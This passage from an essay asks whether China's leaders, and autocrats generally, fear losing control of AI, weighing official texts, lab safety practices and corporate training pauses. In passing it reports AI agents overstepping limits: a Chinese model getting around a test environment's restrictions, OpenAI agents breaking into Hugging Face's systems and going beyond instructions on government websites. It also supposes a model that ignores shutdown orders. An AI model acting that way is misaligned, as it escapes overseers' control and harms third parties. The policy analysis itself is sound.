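Control can also mean political obedience. Sheehan and Singer describe the Party's focus on the content of information as unwavering, and the 2026 framework treats illegal information in a model's output as a risk created by manipulated prompts and unsuitable training data. Censors would regard a chatbot as out of control if it wrote an essay against Xi at a student's request, even though it was doing what the student wanted and the student could close it at any time.

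At the Politburo session in April 2025, Xi also used "controllable" to mean independence from foreign suppliers. He asked for an "independent, controllable" base of AI hardware and software, and later for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable", according to Business Recorder. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* interprets the request for a "self-controlled" system as essentially a call for technological independence. The 2026 framework also lists foreign export controls among the risks, because they could cut China off from chips, software and tools.

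A Chinese model that ignored every order to shut down would still pass the test of independence, because the test concerns who built the model, not whether anyone can stop it. Pursuing independence may even make a government less cautious, because it has to develop powerful systems quickly to stop relying on someone else's. Counting how often the word appears in Chinese speeches would therefore greatly overstate the fear of runaway AI.

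### Official texts on the Party's security

The official Chinese statement that comes closest to linking AI with the Party's hold on power came from a meeting Xi led on 30 May 2023. The meeting called for efforts to "safeguard political security" and improve the governance of internet data and AI, according to The Hindu's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures*. In Chinese official language, "political security" means above all the Party's rule.

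However, the sentence only places the two tasks side by side. Officials worried about dissidents using AI to write leaflets could have written it as easily as officials worried about AI seizing power. Later texts describe the stakes more broadly. China Daily reported that the researcher Wang Yingchun, in a commentary on the regulator's website, said the 2025 framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, a scholar at Tongji University went a little further and argued that China should class existential risk from AI as a national security issue. None of these people wrote that an uncontrolled AI could overthrow the Party or endanger its general secretary.

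Autocrats' silence about the risk that AI could remove them isn't strong evidence that none of them has considered it. A general secretary who feared that his own security AI might remove him would have little reason to say so publicly, since that would reveal a vulnerability to his rivals. Foreigners have been more direct, as Musk was in Beijing. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that a catastrophe would harm the interests of China's rulers, who should therefore favour precautions that take little money or effort. This is a modest conclusion, because such precautions are worth taking even for a ruler who considers the danger remote.

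There is even less evidence from autocracies outside China. Russia and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China had proposed. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela also signed, but so did Brazil, a democracy, so membership is not evidence of an autocrat's fears. Russia would be a valuable comparison with China because Putin answers to no strong party, but Russia's AI industry is not close to China's level, and he has not had to decide whether to deploy a comparable domestic system.

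### Whether autocracies are more prone to disaster

Some writers expect autocracies to be more careless with AI than democracies. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) that China was especially likely to cause an AI disaster by accident because it was lax about technological hazards and had a record of mishandling crises. They compared the danger to the 1986 explosion at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl nuclear plant.

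Drexel and Kelley's argument could hold even if a ruler is terrified of AI. Soviet leaders did not want a reactor to explode, and officials who hide bad news can thwart cautious leaders as well as careless ones. If they are right, the weak point is the assumption that a ruler's caution will make the state act cautiously.

China's position has changed since 2023. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of large general-purpose models as a distant concern while China's models lagged behind American ones. As the gap closed, they began to emphasize safety more in speeches. She leaves open whether the change is sincere and whether action will follow. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

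Drexel and Kelley's worry still looks reasonable, judging by the practices of Chinese AI labs. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* describes the safety and transparency practices of every leading Chinese AI company as worse than those of Elon Musk's xAI. The essay suggests that a binding law at least as strong as California's SB 53 would show that China was serious. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

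The best-known escapes of 2026, however, were American. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and over the summer other OpenAI agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions. American companies disclose more and American reporters can investigate them, so these incidents don't show that democracies are more accident-prone. A Chinese laboratory might have had similar accidents that nobody outside it has heard about.

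That would be a serious problem for other countries as well as for the ruler. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The channel will help only if somebody in each capital learns of an incident in time to use it.

### Restraint without the threat of exile or prison

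Some of the clearest restraint so far has come from people who don't expect exile or execution if they fail. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' behaviour on US government websites. It would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

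OpenAI had already paused one kind of training for two weeks that summer while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. The company added that its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. OpenAI has also promised to argue for international standards on when AI development should slow or stop.

These pauses delayed valuable systems because of doubts about control, and no one has shown that the Chinese framework has done the same. They affected training, not a decision to give a system real power. But OpenAI's executives risked money, reputation and perhaps their jobs, not their lives. Condon reports that lawmakers and technical experts had been pressing the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. If such reasons are enough to stop a company, a similar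 pause in Beijing would not by itself prove that Xi was afraid for himself.

Trump, who faces far less personal risk than a typical autocrat, was less willing to slow AI development. After his September meeting with Xi, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. On 29 September, he nevertheless signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

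Xi's speeches and Trump's remark appear to fit the prediction that the autocrat will be more cautious, but a simpler explanation is that the country that is ahead has less reason to call for restraint than the country that is behind. That explanation doesn't fit perfectly either, because China's government and state media have not consistently called for a slower race. When Anthropic called for slower development, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked the idea as a Cold War tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

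### Other explanations for China's conduct

China is the only autocracy near the frontier of AI, so no other kind of autocrat has faced the same decision. Comparing China with the United States doesn't isolate the effect of Xi's personal stakes, since the two countries also differ in wealth, computing power, law and position in the AI race.

A Chinese leader who expected to die peacefully in office would still have good reasons to talk about human control of AI. Lu thinks China needs to address other countries' fears about safety if it wants to lead them. Schaefer sees the World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. Restrictions that look like caution may also have another purpose. Before China introduced new AI export controls in the autumn of 2026, Arcesati was unsure whether talk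 of limiting foreign access to Chinese models came from fear of unsafe AI or of losing know-how.

A government concerned about public safety, trade or prestige could be expected to produce the speeches and frameworks that China has produced. Those concerns give Xi much less reason to withdraw a capable AI system from his own guards while leaving an equally uncontrollable one in the country's factories. Doing so would be evidence of a personal motive, but the decision would almost certainly be secret.
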